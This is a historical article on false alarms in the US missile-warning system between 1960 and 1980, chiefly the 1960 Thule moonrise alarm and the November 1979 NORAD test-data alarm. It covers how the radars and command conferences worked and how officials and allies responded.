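# False Alarms in the United States Missile-Warning System, 1960 to 1980

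## How the United States watched for missiles and what an alarm set in motion

The United States missile-warning system was a network of radars, satellites, computers and command posts built to detect a Soviet nuclear attack while the missiles were still in flight. The first radar site began operating in Greenland in 1960, and by 1980 the network reached from the Arctic to Florida and into orbit. Several times in those twenty years it produced a false alarm, reporting an attack when there was none. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 led to congressional inquiries. Much of what the public knows about the system comes from those inquiries and from papers the government declassified later.

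Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, divide the warning system into three parts: the sensors, the computers and communication lines that analyse and carry the data, and the command posts where officers decide what the data mean.

### Flight times and sensors

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) launched from land in the Soviet Union would cross the Arctic and hit its target after about 30 minutes. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) fired from off the coast could arrive much sooner. Hart and Goldwater published no figure for SLBMs, but *Strategic Command, Control, and Communications* (Hamre, Davison and Tarpgaard, 1981), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, put the shortest flight of a Soviet ballistic missile at 15 minutes, and possibly less for targets on the coast. SLBMs could also destroy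 many of the ground sensors and command posts before the ICBMs landed. The senators therefore assumed that the system might stay intact only briefly after the first detection. After that, the country would depend on whatever survived, mainly aircraft that had taken off in time.

Satellites would give the first sign of a launch, using infrared detectors that could pick up the heat of a burning missile motor shortly after liftoff. The first operational one went into orbit in 1971, according to *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a once-secret history by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues. They estimated that satellites increased the possible warning of an ICBM coming over the pole from 15 minutes to perhaps 27.

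Next, Pave Paws, a pair of new coastal radars, would detect SLBMs within minutes of launch. Several minutes later, the big northern radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) would detect the ICBMs. BMEWS had a range of about 3,000 miles and could estimate roughly how many warheads were coming and when and where they would hit. PARCS, a radar in North Dakota, would detect the ICBMs only near the end of their flight.

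This order of detection was the basis for the rule of two-sensor confirmation, which official papers call dual phenomenology. Under this rule, radar should also detect any launch that the satellites report. Satellites respond to heat and radars track solid objects, so whatever misleads one is unlikely to mislead the other in the same way. Richard Cammarota, an Air Force officer, wrote in Air & Space Forces Magazine in 1985 that nobody took significant action until a second source had verified the sighting. He allowed an exception for early and substantial evidence from a single source, which makes sense because confirmation takes minutes and an SLBM might leave very little time for it.

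### From the sensors to the command posts

Four command posts received the warnings. The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint command of the United States and Canada, gathered the data inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado and judged whether North America was under attack. Strategic Air Command (SAC), in Nebraska, controlled the nuclear bombers and the land-based missiles. The National Military Command Center (NMCC) in the Pentagon served the President, the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officer. The fourth post was the NMCC's alternate at Fort Ritchie, Maryland.

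The four posts did not all receive the same data by the same route. In 1980 the arrangement looked like this:

| Sensor | Place | Main use | Posts with a direct feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared satellites | Orbit | Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs | All four |
| Pave Paws | Massachusetts, California | SLBMs from the Atlantic and Pacific | All four |
| BMEWS | Greenland, Alaska, Britain | ICBMs over the Arctic | NORAD only |
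| Two older radars | Florida | SLBMs from the Gulf of Mexico | NORAD only |
| PARCS | North Dakota | ICBMs near the end of flight | NORAD only |
| Cobra Dane | Shemya, Alaska | Soviet missile tests, ICBM launches | NORAD only |

NORAD analysed the data that only it received and sent the results to the other three posts. Those posts received SLBM data directly from the sensors, but NORAD also sent them its own analysis of that data. A duty officer at SAC or the Pentagon could therefore compare two displays of a submarine attack, one from the sensors and one from NORAD. An ICBM attack was harder for the officer to check independently, because the satellite report would come directly but the BMEWS report that should confirm it could come only through NORAD.

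NORAD began linking the separate warning systems into one network in 1972, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records with commentary. The computers that did this work in 1979 and 1980 were called 427M. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes their three segments. One processed the warning data, another tracked objects in orbit, and the third handled all communications. The communications segment used one computer for live data and a second as a backup. GAO considered this segment the most critical because everything passed through it.

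Outgoing warnings passed through a device called a multiplexer. Richard DeLauer, a senior Pentagon official, told a hearing of the House Committee on Government Operations that the multiplexer formatted the main computer's output for the communications line and added information so that SAC and the Pentagon could identify and interpret the message (*Failures of the North American Air Defense Command's (NORAD) Attack Warning Systems*, 1981).

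NORAD also sent messages constantly to check that its lines were open. Until the summer of 1980, these messages had the same format as a report of a real attack, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. The NORAD command post had no display of the messages going out to the other command posts.

### The three conferences

When the data suggested a launch, or were merely ambiguous, officers at the four posts conferred by telephone. There were three levels of conference.

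The first and routine level was the missile display conference, in which duty officers compared what they saw. It ended when NORAD's commander decided whether there was a threat to North America. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 and 2,159 in just the first half of 1980, or about four a day and then about twelve. They did not explain the rise. Many natural events in the atmosphere and on the ground give off infrared that resembles a missile's, and a detector sensitive enough to miss no launch will pick up many of them. Officers also held a conference when someone moved or reconfigured a sensor in a way that might produce odd readings.

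In addition to the routine traffic, detections of possible threats to North America led to 78 conferences in 1979, or one or two a week, and 69 in the first half of 1980, or between two and three a week.

Less often, a fault in a computer, a program or a communications device generated a warning when no sensor had detected anything. NORAD spokesmen told the senators that this might happen two or three times a year. They were estimating from memory, since nobody had kept records of such faults before June 1980.

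If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, the next step was a threat assessment conference, a call that brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and started steps to protect the forces. Some of the best evidence of how these calls went comes from William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the NMCC connected Odom to one after a West Coast radar indicated, with high confidence, an SLBM that would come down 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In his memorandum to Brzezinski, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) described hearing NORAD repeat its confidence in the system and wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

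The duty officer at the Pentagon considered a further call, code-named NUCFLASH, which would have brought in Brzezinski, the Secretary of Defense and General David Jones, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer held off because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. Evidently Jones was not yet on the line, although Hart and Goldwater list the Chairman as a participant in a threat assessment conference. Participation seems not to have followed the written procedure strictly.

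The next spring a Soviet training exercise set off another threat assessment conference. Submarines launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, and the "threat fan" of one missile, the area where it might come down, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) records that SAC changed its readiness at 9:30 in the evening, two minutes before the NMCC convened the conference. At 9:32 the President's airborne command post, an aircraft from which leaders could direct the forces if the ground centers were destroyed, began to roll. Five minutes later it was clear that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, on Soviet territory, and the conference ended.

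Hart and Goldwater list four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980. GAO adds a fifth, on 6 June 1980, but a White House memorandum written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), places the alarm below that level, so the correct count is probably four. This rate was not new. When a computer mistake caused PARCS to produce a false warning on 21 June 1978, Odom's *Daily Report Item* (1978) called the resulting seven-minute conference the third of that year. Odom added that an attack had looked very unlikely from the start, because PARCS came so late in the order of detection that other sensors should have picked up the missiles first.

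The last level, the missile attack conference, would have brought in the President and all the senior officials. By October 1980 nobody had convened one. Carter did take part in Ivory Item, an exercise with a mock ICBM attack. David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy, later told the National Security Archive that more than 20 people were on the line and that the President had no idea who most of them were. No conference could release nuclear warheads by itself, since only the President had that authority.

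### Why the bombers moved first

Until June 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of a missile attack, without waiting for the conferences to finish. The crews went to their aircraft, started the engines, and waited for an order to take off or shut down.

The reason was that a bomber on a runway is easy to destroy. Land-based missiles had hardened silos and submarines could hide, but a bomber could survive only by being in the air when the warheads arrived. In the 1950s and 1960s, SAC kept some nuclear-armed bombers flying at all times. In *False Missile Alerts*, a June 1980 memorandum to Carter, Secretary of Defense Harold Brown (1980) wrote that warning had since become good enough for the bombers to stay on the ground and still get away. But this meant SAC had to raise their readiness on any warning, however unlikely it might look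 afterwards.

An unnecessary engine start did very little harm, and crews practised it often, whereas ignoring a real warning could have led to the loss of the bomber force. Commanders could also send bombers up and then call them back, an advantage that Wainstein and colleagues point out. Nobody can recall a missile, so launch on warning, which means firing missiles after a report of attack but before the attack lands, was a far graver step than anything SAC did with its bombers in these alarms.

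### The system in 1960

Very little of this existed when the first well-known false alarm occurred. The only BMEWS site then operating was at Thule, Greenland, which became operational on 30 September 1960. According to the Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the full plan called for three sites with overlapping coverage and at least 15 minutes of warning before impact. The second site, in Alaska, did not open until June 1961.

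No warning satellites were in service, so officers could not check a report from Thule against an infrared detection. Air Force headquarters had rejected a plan to send ICBM data directly from the site to SAC, so SAC would receive the data from NORAD. NORAD was still using an interim display at its old combat center, six years before the complex inside Cheyenne Mountain opened.

On 5 October 1960, five days after Thule began operating, its radar picked up echoes from the moon and the system reported a possible missile threat. On 9 November 1979, simulated data entered NORAD's live computers, which then showed a mass attack. On 3 June 1980, and again three days later, a failed chip in the multiplexer caused NORAD's messages to SAC and the Pentagon to report missiles that no sensor had detected. Officers recognised all these alarms as false before anyone fired a weapon. Readers of the record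 still disagree about whether the alarms confirmed fears about fast, literal machines, showed human checks working as intended, or revealed a danger in the whole organisation, including its people and procedures.

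## The moonrise alarm at Thule, October 1960

The site at Thule was working but unfinished when the Moon rose in front of it on 5 October 1960. It had four detection radars, each with a fixed reflector 165 feet high and 400 feet wide. Together they covered an arc of 160 degrees over northern Europe and north central Asia. Each radar sent out two flat beams, called fans, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. A missile climbing out of the Soviet Union would cross the lower fan and, a minute or two later, the upper one. A computer could use the two crossings to estimate the trajectory and predict roughly where the warhead would land.

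The site did not yet have a tracking radar, which could follow a single object across the sky and so rule out false alarms. The original plan included several, but the Air Force was short of money and opened Thule without them. According to Air Defense Command, construction of the first began the same month as the alarm, and testing ran until December 1961.

About 700 employees of the main contractor, the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), operated and supported the site, and they still had to finish calibrating and testing it. Fully automatic operation began only on 31 January 1961 (NORAD, 1961). When the Alaskan site was at the same early stage, its staff sent warnings by voice or teletype to Colorado, where someone entered them into the display by hand. Thule probably worked in much the same way in October 1960.

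In March 1960 Tom Driberg, a British member of Parliament, asked how the warning system's planned Yorkshire site would tell missiles from meteor trails, satellites or flocks of birds. The minister, George Ward, replied that identification was "practically instantaneous" and "very certain", according to Hansard (1960), the parliamentary record. The US Air Force had asked in 1957 for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects. Neither list included the Moon. Yet engineers in Trinidad had used a prototype radar to test reflections from the Moon in the first half of 1960, so at least some of the people involved knew that a radar beam could reach the Moon and return.

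### What NORAD's staff had in front of them

NORAD's combat center was a windowless three-story building at Ent Air Force Base in Colorado Springs. Its new missile display could show where missiles had come from and where they would land, the minutes left until the next impact, a summary of the threat over five minutes, and the condition of the radar site.

As the Moon rose, its echoes appeared in the lower fan and the alarm in Colorado went to level five, the highest. Twenty minutes later the Moon reached the upper fan. The computer predicted no impacts, and Air Defense Command wrote that NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false for that reason. Wainstein and colleagues give the same reason and add that SAC also treated it as false. They mention echoes in only one fan, which would fit the first twenty minutes.

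So the alarm could reach its top level without a single predicted impact. The staff could check such an alarm by waiting a few minutes, because a real attack should have produced impact predictions as the first missiles passed from one fan to the other. An ICBM's whole flight lasted only about half an hour, so no missile could have spent twenty minutes climbing 3.5 degrees. It is unclear whether anybody waited long enough to use this second clue.

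The senior officer that day seems to have been Air Marshal Roy Slemon of the Royal Canadian Air Force, NORAD's deputy commander. A popular retelling, Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, instead names Colonel Robert Gould as acting commander. Both men may have been involved, with Gould running the center and Slemon making the decision.

Whoever made the decision did not know what had caused the echoes. Only a later investigation confirmed that it was the Moon. Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, a profile of the RCA engineer Brainerd Holmes, says that Holmes was woken in New Jersey and worked out the cause from a description over the telephone. Scripps News reports that NORAD called Greenland and asked someone there to check the radar. Both calls may well have happened, but it is harder to believe that Holmes was in bed. The Moon was about a day past full, so it would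 have risen at Thule not long after sunset, which in early October is mid-afternoon in Colorado and about six in the evening in New Jersey. Either Time embellished the story or Holmes got the call some hours later, long after the alarm had ended.

### How the Moon could pass for a missile

A radar measures distance by timing an echo. The pulse travels out and back at the speed of light, *c*, so an echo that returns after time *t* came from a distance of *ct*/2. An object 3,000 km away returns an echo after 20 milliseconds.

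The radar sends a new pulse at a regular interval, *T*, and starts timing again with each one. This works as long as every echo gets back before the next pulse leaves. If an echo takes longer, the receiver cannot tell which pulse it belongs to and times it from the latest one. The apparent distance is then

*c*(*t* mod *T*)/2

where *t* mod *T* is the time left over after subtracting as many whole intervals as will fit into *t*.

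To work this out for Thule we need the pulse interval. Electronics World's *Ballistic Missile Early Warning System* (1960) put the radars' range at up to 3,000 nautical miles, or 5,556 km. An echo from that distance takes about 37 milliseconds, so the interval had to be at least about that long for the radar to measure the full range without confusion. If it was exactly 37 milliseconds, the calculation for a Moon 384,000 km away goes like this:

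- The echo takes 2 × 384,000 / 299,792 = 2.5618 seconds.
- Sixty-nine whole intervals fit into that time, and they take up 2.5530 seconds.
- The remainder is 0.0088 seconds.
- The apparent distance is 299,792 × 0.0088 / 2, or about 1,300 km.

The radar had sent out 69 more pulses before the echo came back, so the Moon appeared to be 1,300 km away.

This figure is only an illustration, because small changes in the interval make a large difference. With an interval of 38 milliseconds instead of 37, the Moon would have appeared about 2,400 km away. Its true distance also varies by tens of thousands of kilometres over a month. But the apparent distance can never exceed *cT*/2, about 5,500 km for a 37-millisecond interval, so whatever the exact numbers were, the Moon had to appear somewhere in the region where the radar was searching for missiles.

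The Moon is so large that its echo was strong enough to matter despite its distance. It reflects only about 7 percent of the radar energy that hits it, but is still equivalent to a target of more than 600 billion square metres. Echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance, and the Moon is 96 times as far away as a missile at 4,000 km, so its echo is about 85 million times weaker for the same reflecting area. Even so, the Moon's echo would be several thousand times stronger than that of a one-square-metre warhead at 4,000 km.

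The Moon's size also helps explain how one object could look like many. The Moon is half a degree wide and climbs slowly, so it stayed in the fan much longer than a missile would, while the radar beam swept back and forth every few seconds. Each sweep could produce a new set of detections. The edge of the Moon's visible face is also about 1,700 km farther from Earth than the middle, so a single short pulse comes back as a smear of echoes lasting up to 12 milliseconds. A system built to detect small, separate objects could register that smear as several objects in a line.

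*BMEWS* (McManus, 1996), a memoir by a technician who arrived at Thule after the alarm, gives a similar explanation. The angles, speeds and frequency shifts of the echoes did not match those of a missile, McManus wrote, but there were so many echoes that they overwhelmed the computer. The official histories do not mention an overload. If McManus is right, the computer had the information it needed to reject the Moon. Later writers have often used the episode as an example of a machine doing exactly what its makers built it to do, but by his account the computer also lacked the capacity to handle so many echoes.

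### What the engineers changed

Air Defense Command recorded that a permanent fix stopped the Moon's echoes from reaching the computer. Wainstein and colleagues describe the fix as improved gating, a way of filtering out unwanted signals. McManus remembered a device called the "Moon Gater", which the staff switched on whenever they expected the Moon to rise in one of the radar's sectors. The device changed the receiver's frequency every second and a half.

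The fix works because the Moon's echo takes much longer to return than a missile's. A missile's echo returns within 37 milliseconds, nearly always before the next change of frequency, so the receiver can still pick it up. The Moon's echo takes 2.6 seconds, and by then the receiver has moved to another frequency. The transmitter has to change frequency too, or the receiver would lose the missiles as well. Scripps News likewise describes a radar that changed frequency faster than its signals could get to the Moon and back. Two changes can fit into 2.6 seconds, so the radar would have needed at least three frequencies. With only two, some of the Moon's echoes would have arrived just as the receiver switched back to the original one. As a minor side effect, McManus recalled, the receivers ran slightly out of tune, which turned the monitoring lights from green to yellow.

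The Moon was the first source of false alarms at the new sites, and the second was electrical interference from vehicles driving near the reflectors and from the equipment that technicians used to test the receivers. These alarms appeared in only one fan, and NORAD's staff did not take them very seriously. The engineers fitted suppressors to the vehicles and moved the test equipment into screened rooms.

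Satellites and pieces of satellites caused more trouble. They set off alarms in both fans, at Thule and then in Alaska, so the staff could not dismiss the alarms as coming from only one fan. The Air Force discovered this problem only after putting the system into service, and in July 1961 the engineers installed another modification to keep satellite data from causing alarms.

### How the story grew

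The alarm was public knowledge within two months. On 29 November members of Parliament asked the British Prime Minister, Harold Macmillan, about it and were told that no British forces, and no American forces in Britain, had gone on alert (Hansard, 1960). In December another member, Konni Zilliacus, asked for some arrangement that would at least let Britain know when the Americans had an alarm (Hansard, 1960).

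Later accounts disagree about the number of missiles. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports dozens, and Time's *Actuals*, a review of a CBS television re-enactment from the Kennedy years, reports more than a hundred. Today I Found Out reports nearly a thousand, and McManus wrote of thousands of warnings. Neither official history gives a number. The accounts may disagree partly because they count different things, since the Moon could have produced a new warning with every sweep of the beam. A thousand missiles would also have been hard to believe at the time, because American intelligence had estimated that the Soviet Union might be able to launch about 100 ICBMs by 1960.

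The claim that the computers were 99.9 percent certain of an attack has even less evidence to support it. Wright (2015) repeats it in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, a post on the blog of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. Air Defense Command's list of what the display could show includes no measure of certainty. The closest figure in the command's history is 99 percent, the expected chance that the detection and tracking radars together would detect an ICBM raid. That is different from the chance that a reported attack was real, and Thule did not have the tracking radars.

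Gulf News's claim that the report put NORAD on its maximum alert level has a firmer basis, because level five was the highest alarm at the time. But the level only described the warning. Raising the readiness of the bombers and missiles was a separate decision, and neither history mentions anyone making it.

In some accounts, the forces nevertheless prepared for war. Time's profile of Holmes describes a "frantic flap" across the continent, with bombers poised on the runways. Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 5 Oktober 1960*, a Danish chronology of the peace movement, quotes a more dramatic version from Marc Ian Barasch's *The Little Black Book of Atomic War*, in which aircraft took off, crews fuelled missiles and "Fingers were definitely placed on buttons". Barasch's book is not very reliable. It calls the Greenland radar White Alice, which was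 a communications network in Alaska. Time's account is more plausible, but bombers on the runways are weak evidence of preparations for war. SAC kept up to half of its bombers on 15-minute ground alert in the early 1960s, so armed bombers would have been near the runways on any day.

Barasch also wrote that it took twenty minutes to work out what had happened. The Moon took the same time to move from the lower fan to the upper one, and somebody may have confused the two intervals. The official histories do not record how long the staff took to dismiss the alarm.

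Other errors are easier to settle. Today I Found Out says the system went into service on the day of the alarm, but it had done so five days earlier. It also sets the scene inside Cheyenne Mountain, and McManus says the mountain's doors were closed and locked for several hours. Workers did not start tunnelling there until 1961. McManus is a useful source on the equipment at Thule, which a technician would have known well, but evidently learned of the events in Colorado second-hand.

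### The question about Khrushchev

In the best-known part of the story, Slemon asks where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, is. An officer answers that Khrushchev is in New York, and everyone concludes that the Soviet Union would be unlikely to attack the United States with its leader there. Khrushchev really was in New York that day, attending the United Nations General Assembly.

The exchange was in print within about a year. Amerikai Magyar Szó (1961), a Hungarian-American newspaper, quoted the question and answer in an article against civil defence. The quotation may have come from John Hubbell's account in Reader's Digest that same year. Even earlier, in March 1961, the British member of Parliament Fenner Brockway linked Slemon to the alarm, telling the Commons that "we were very fortunate" to have had him there (Hansard, 1961).

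This is fairly good evidence for a story of its kind, because it names an officer and appeared while the people involved could still have contradicted it. But it is second-hand, and neither official history mentions the question. Slemon may well have asked it, since it was an obvious question. The answer is much less likely to have decided the matter. Both histories attribute the decision to the missing impact predictions, which would have been missing even if Khrushchev had been in Moscow.

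## The test-data alarm of November 1979

On the morning of 9 November 1979, the displays at NORAD showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The data came from a simulated attack for testing the 427M computers and had somehow crossed into the live warning system. Harold Brown wrote the fullest official account for President Carter later that month, and it survives in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of White House papers.

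### The first eight minutes

The 427M system handled the simulated attack like any other warning and automatically sent it to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that it was false, so they began the alerting and checking procedures for a mass raid. At about the same time, the deputy director for operations at the NMCC called a threat assessment conference. Brown did not mention the routine missile display conference that normally came first, so the officers may have skipped it.

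Within sixty seconds, officers at SAC and the NMCC had noticed details that a real attack could not have produced. NORAD's staff began to see inconsistencies after about a minute. The simulated data kept coming for three minutes, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation. Brown wrote that the officers had conclusively judged the threat false within six minutes of the first alarm. Nobody called a missile attack conference, so neither Carter nor Brown took part in the decision.

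By then, ten American and Canadian fighters had taken off from three bases, according to a June 1980 newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital archive. Fighters cannot stop ballistic missiles, but NORAD would have needed them against any bombers that followed. Commanders recalled them within a few minutes, and none carried nuclear weapons, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), a briefing for the NATO allies. The President's airborne command post also took off from Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, without the President or the Secretary of Defense, who were supposed to command from it.

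According to the telegram, the fighters had taken off "because of an alert prior to that time". Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, took this to mean an alert before the false alarm and objected that there had been none. The National Security Archive repeats his objection. But the previous sentence in the telegram is about the commands dismissing the data in less than six minutes. "Prior to that time" may only mean before they dismissed it, in which case the telegram was right.

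UPI (2019) puts the alarm at 3 a.m., a time probably taken from a telephone call that woke Brzezinski at that hour. That call more likely took place in June 1980.

Sources also disagree about how long the alarm lasted. The Air Force Historical Foundation gives eight minutes, while Brown gave less than six. Brown counted from the first alarm to the officers' judgment that the threat was false. The Foundation counts from the appearance of the data to NORAD's assessment of its confidence that no strategic attack was under way, which may have come a little later. This explanation is uncertain, because the State Department told the allies by telegram that all the commands, which should include NORAD, had identified the data as false in under six minutes. But Pentagon officials had cleared the telegram, so its figure may be Brown's. The officers probably agreed within six minutes that the threat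 was false, and NORAD's formal assessment probably followed about two minutes later.

According to the headline of a 2020 National Security Archive collection, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". This is almost certainly a mistake. The Foundation's entry has the same eight minutes and nearly the same wording, but with "no" before "strategic attack", so somebody may have dropped the "no". If NORAD had concluded that an attack was underway, the next step would have been a missile attack conference with the President, and there was none. NORAD officers also told Senator Hart at a later briefing that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start. The Foundation's entry has errors (it dates the film *WarGames* to 1980 instead of 1983), but the other evidence supports it on this point.

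### How a test reached the live display

Based on Pentagon briefings, newspapers reported that someone at NORAD had loaded a training tape by mistake. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) also says that a technician mistakenly put a training tape into a NORAD computer. The National Security Archive calls the newspaper version a distortion. NORAD was testing the 427M computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation appeared on the regular warning display. Nobody could explain why.

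There may well have been a tape, since the State Department called the data both a "test tape" and a "recorded test scenario" in its telegram. The newspaper claim that someone picked up the wrong tape is doubtful, because it makes the alarm sound like one employee's careless mistake.

NORAD spent four months investigating the alarm. It set up an Operations Review Board, which worked much like the boards that investigate aircraft accidents. In March 1980 General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, reported the results to the Air Force chief of staff in a letter that the National Security Archive later published. The letter describes a failure of a device called the Message Generator Recorder. The investigators could not reproduce the failure, even in a final test on 14 February, and Hartinger did not know whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

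GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) was more definite, attributing the system's false warnings to a bad chip and "lax test procedures". The chip was the cause in June 1980, so the lax procedures must be the explanation for November 1979. They explain why a simulated attack was running so close to the live displays, but not how its data reached them, and Hartinger's investigators never found out.

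NORAD ran tests on the 427M system because it had nowhere else to run them. The command had brought the system on line in 1979 while still developing it, and in 1981 GAO did not expect it to reach initial operational capability until November of that year. When Hart asked why NORAD had allowed development testing on these computers, the briefers said the command had seen the problem and asked for a separate test computer. The request had failed for lack of funds.

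Brown wrote of a "test computer" that staff could connect to the main system. This may have been one of the backup machines inside Cheyenne Mountain. A backup needs a connection to the live system to take over from it, which would make it a risky place to run a simulated attack.

### Why the attack looked real

A simulated attack must resemble a real one to be useful for testing. According to Wright, the displays showed an all-out strike designed to destroy command centers, bombers and land-based missiles, the kind of attack the officers had practised for.

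The false attack of November 1979 was much harder to doubt than the random numbers of June 1980, when the failed chip put 2s into NORAD's messages. In June, the number of missiles kept changing without any logical pattern, and SAC and the Pentagon saw different attacks. Hart and Goldwater list both oddities among the reasons officers dismissed the data. In November, the attack was coherent, and Wright notes that the warning appeared at all four command posts. An officer who telephoned another post to compare displays could have found that they agreed, but this would have been very weak evidence of a real attack, because the posts had all received the same false data from NORAD.

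Comparing the display with the sensors was more useful. The NORAD display showed more than 200 SLBMs in flight, but Brown reported that the satellites and radars were working normally, and that the satellites had detected no matching launches and the radars no SLBMs. He credited the direct feeds to SAC and the NMCC with exposing the problem in under a minute. The satellites were probably the better evidence in that first minute, because the radars might not yet have had time to detect anything.

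The size of the simulated attack also helped show that the alarm was false. A sensor might miss one missile, but working satellites and radars would not all miss 200. A simulation of one or two missiles would have been harder to rule out this way, as the rocket body of 3 October had been.

Gulf News describes the attack as coming from "a Soviet submarine", which cannot be right if Brown's figure of more than 200 SLBMs is correct. Soviet submarines of the time carried at most 16 ballistic missiles each, so launching that many would have taken at least 13 submarines. The Archive's headline gives a total of 1,400 missiles, which doesn't necessarily conflict with Brown's figure, because he counted only SLBMs and the rest could have been ICBMs.

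### Did nuclear forces go on alert?

Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered increased alert measures for American nuclear forces. The State Department told the allies the same about strategic nuclear units. Wright, however, writes that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, writes that the bomber and missile forces "went on full alert". The New York Times, as quoted by Gulf News, reported only a "low level alert" at missile bases.

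Wright's version is what one would expect from SAC's rules, which called for alerting the crews on any sign of attack. The duty officer followed them in June 1980 but, if Brown was right, not in November 1979, perhaps because doubts arose so quickly. But the rules could also explain a mistake in the later accounts, since a writer who knew that SAC had alerted the crews in June could easily assume it had done the same in November.

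Brown's denial is the best evidence. He made it in a top-secret report to the President, and it was broad enough to cover an engine start. But he was also defending the system, which he considered vindicated, so his word isn't conclusive. A "full alert" is very unlikely. Some of the missile bases may have taken a brief precaution, but the available records are inconclusive.

### Keeping tests out of the live system

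Brown's first remedy was a rule that nobody could connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating it in advance and warning everyone concerned. He told Carter that this had eliminated the possibility of another such incident. The Pentagon also began reviewing its procedures for launching fighters and airborne command posts.

Less than four months later, test data was mistaken for real data twice in two days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March, during tests of the Pave Paws radar in California, which was not yet in service, the radar's computer identified a simulated missile as real. On 6 March, during a test of the satellite warning system, an operator at a ground station in Australia set a switch incorrectly and sent out test data as real. William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, traced the second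 error to a mistaken order from the station at Buckley, in Colorado.

NORAD convened a missile display conference each time, and no forces reacted. Everyone involved in the 6 March test had received 72 hours' notice and had an open telephone line to the others, so they recognised the error immediately. Brown's approach of giving advance notice seems to have worked well for recognising a false alarm, but it did not prevent one.

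These errors also differed from the November error because they began with the sensors. In November, officers could dismiss the warning because the satellites and radars had detected nothing. Test data from a radar or satellite station would have looked like a genuine detection, and officers who had not been told of the test would have had to check it against another sensor.

The permanent remedy was a separate test center in Colorado Springs, which cost $16 million. It had a working equivalent of the 427M system, with computers leased from Honeywell, but no electrical connection to Cheyenne Mountain. Programmers could develop software there and test it under heavy loads without risk to the live displays. Hart and Goldwater found that the approvals took less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18. The center began operating on 29 September 1980.

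This was a much stronger safeguard than a rule about connecting computers, and GAO concluded that an alarm like the one in November should not happen again. But the safeguard could not have prevented the two errors in March, since neither depended on testing new 427M software inside the mountain.

### Brezhnev's protest and the American reply

Newspapers soon reported the alarm. Defense officials told reporters that they had been sceptical of the warning and had not considered it urgent enough to notify top government or military officials, according to NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), a summary of one of the first press reports. The defense officials probably meant to be reassuring, but their account alarmed the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev.

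Brezhnev sent Carter a message through the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who very probably delivered it on 13 November, although it is usually dated the 14th. Vance (1979), the Secretary of State, wrote in his evening report of 13 November that Dobrynin had delivered it that day, and the State Department's telegram to the allies gives the same date.

Brezhnev wrote that a false signal of a nuclear attack was "fraught with a tremendous danger" and that there should be no errors in such matters, "not 99, but all 100 per cent". Reports that nobody had told Carter or the Secretary of Defense particularly worried him. If they were true, the world could come to the edge of a catastrophe without the President knowing. He also did not accept a computer fault as the whole explanation, since people had made the decisions that followed.

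Brezhnev was largely right about the facts. Hart later asked NORAD why the President and the Secretary of Defense had not heard about the alarm while it was happening, and the officers replied that they had thought it very probably false. But Brezhnev was wrong to add that no other responsible officials had known, because a threat assessment conference had taken place.

Officials in Washington disagreed about whether the protest was sincere. After the Soviet news agency TASS made the same complaint on 15 November, Odom told Brzezinski in *Memorandum From the Military Assistant to the President's Assistant* that the message was the start of a propaganda campaign. NATO was due to decide on 12 December whether to deploy new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe, and Odom feared that the Soviets would use the alarm to turn the public against the missiles. He wanted a sharp reply. Robert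 Gates, then on the White House staff, had drafted a milder one, which the Pentagon thought much too soft.

Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet policy, saw no need to reply. Brzezinski wrote "he is right!!" beside Odom's report of this, but the drafting continued. In a memorandum of 16 November, published by the National Security Archive, Shulman asked whether Americans would not also be concerned to learn that a similar false alert in the Soviet Union had sent up a dozen planes. He was also disturbed by complacency about false alerts, and called the proposed reply "kindergarten stuff". His own version told Brezhnev that his concern was understandable, that the press accounts had been incomplete, and that the safeguards had worked reliably.

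The allies had begun to ask questions about the alarm. The Dutch defence ministry urgently requested information because it expected a question in parliament on 15 November, and the Pentagon briefed the Dutch attaché on 14 November. At the end of the month, the State Department sent all the NATO capitals its account of the alarm and warned them that Moscow might use the incident to weaken support for the missiles.

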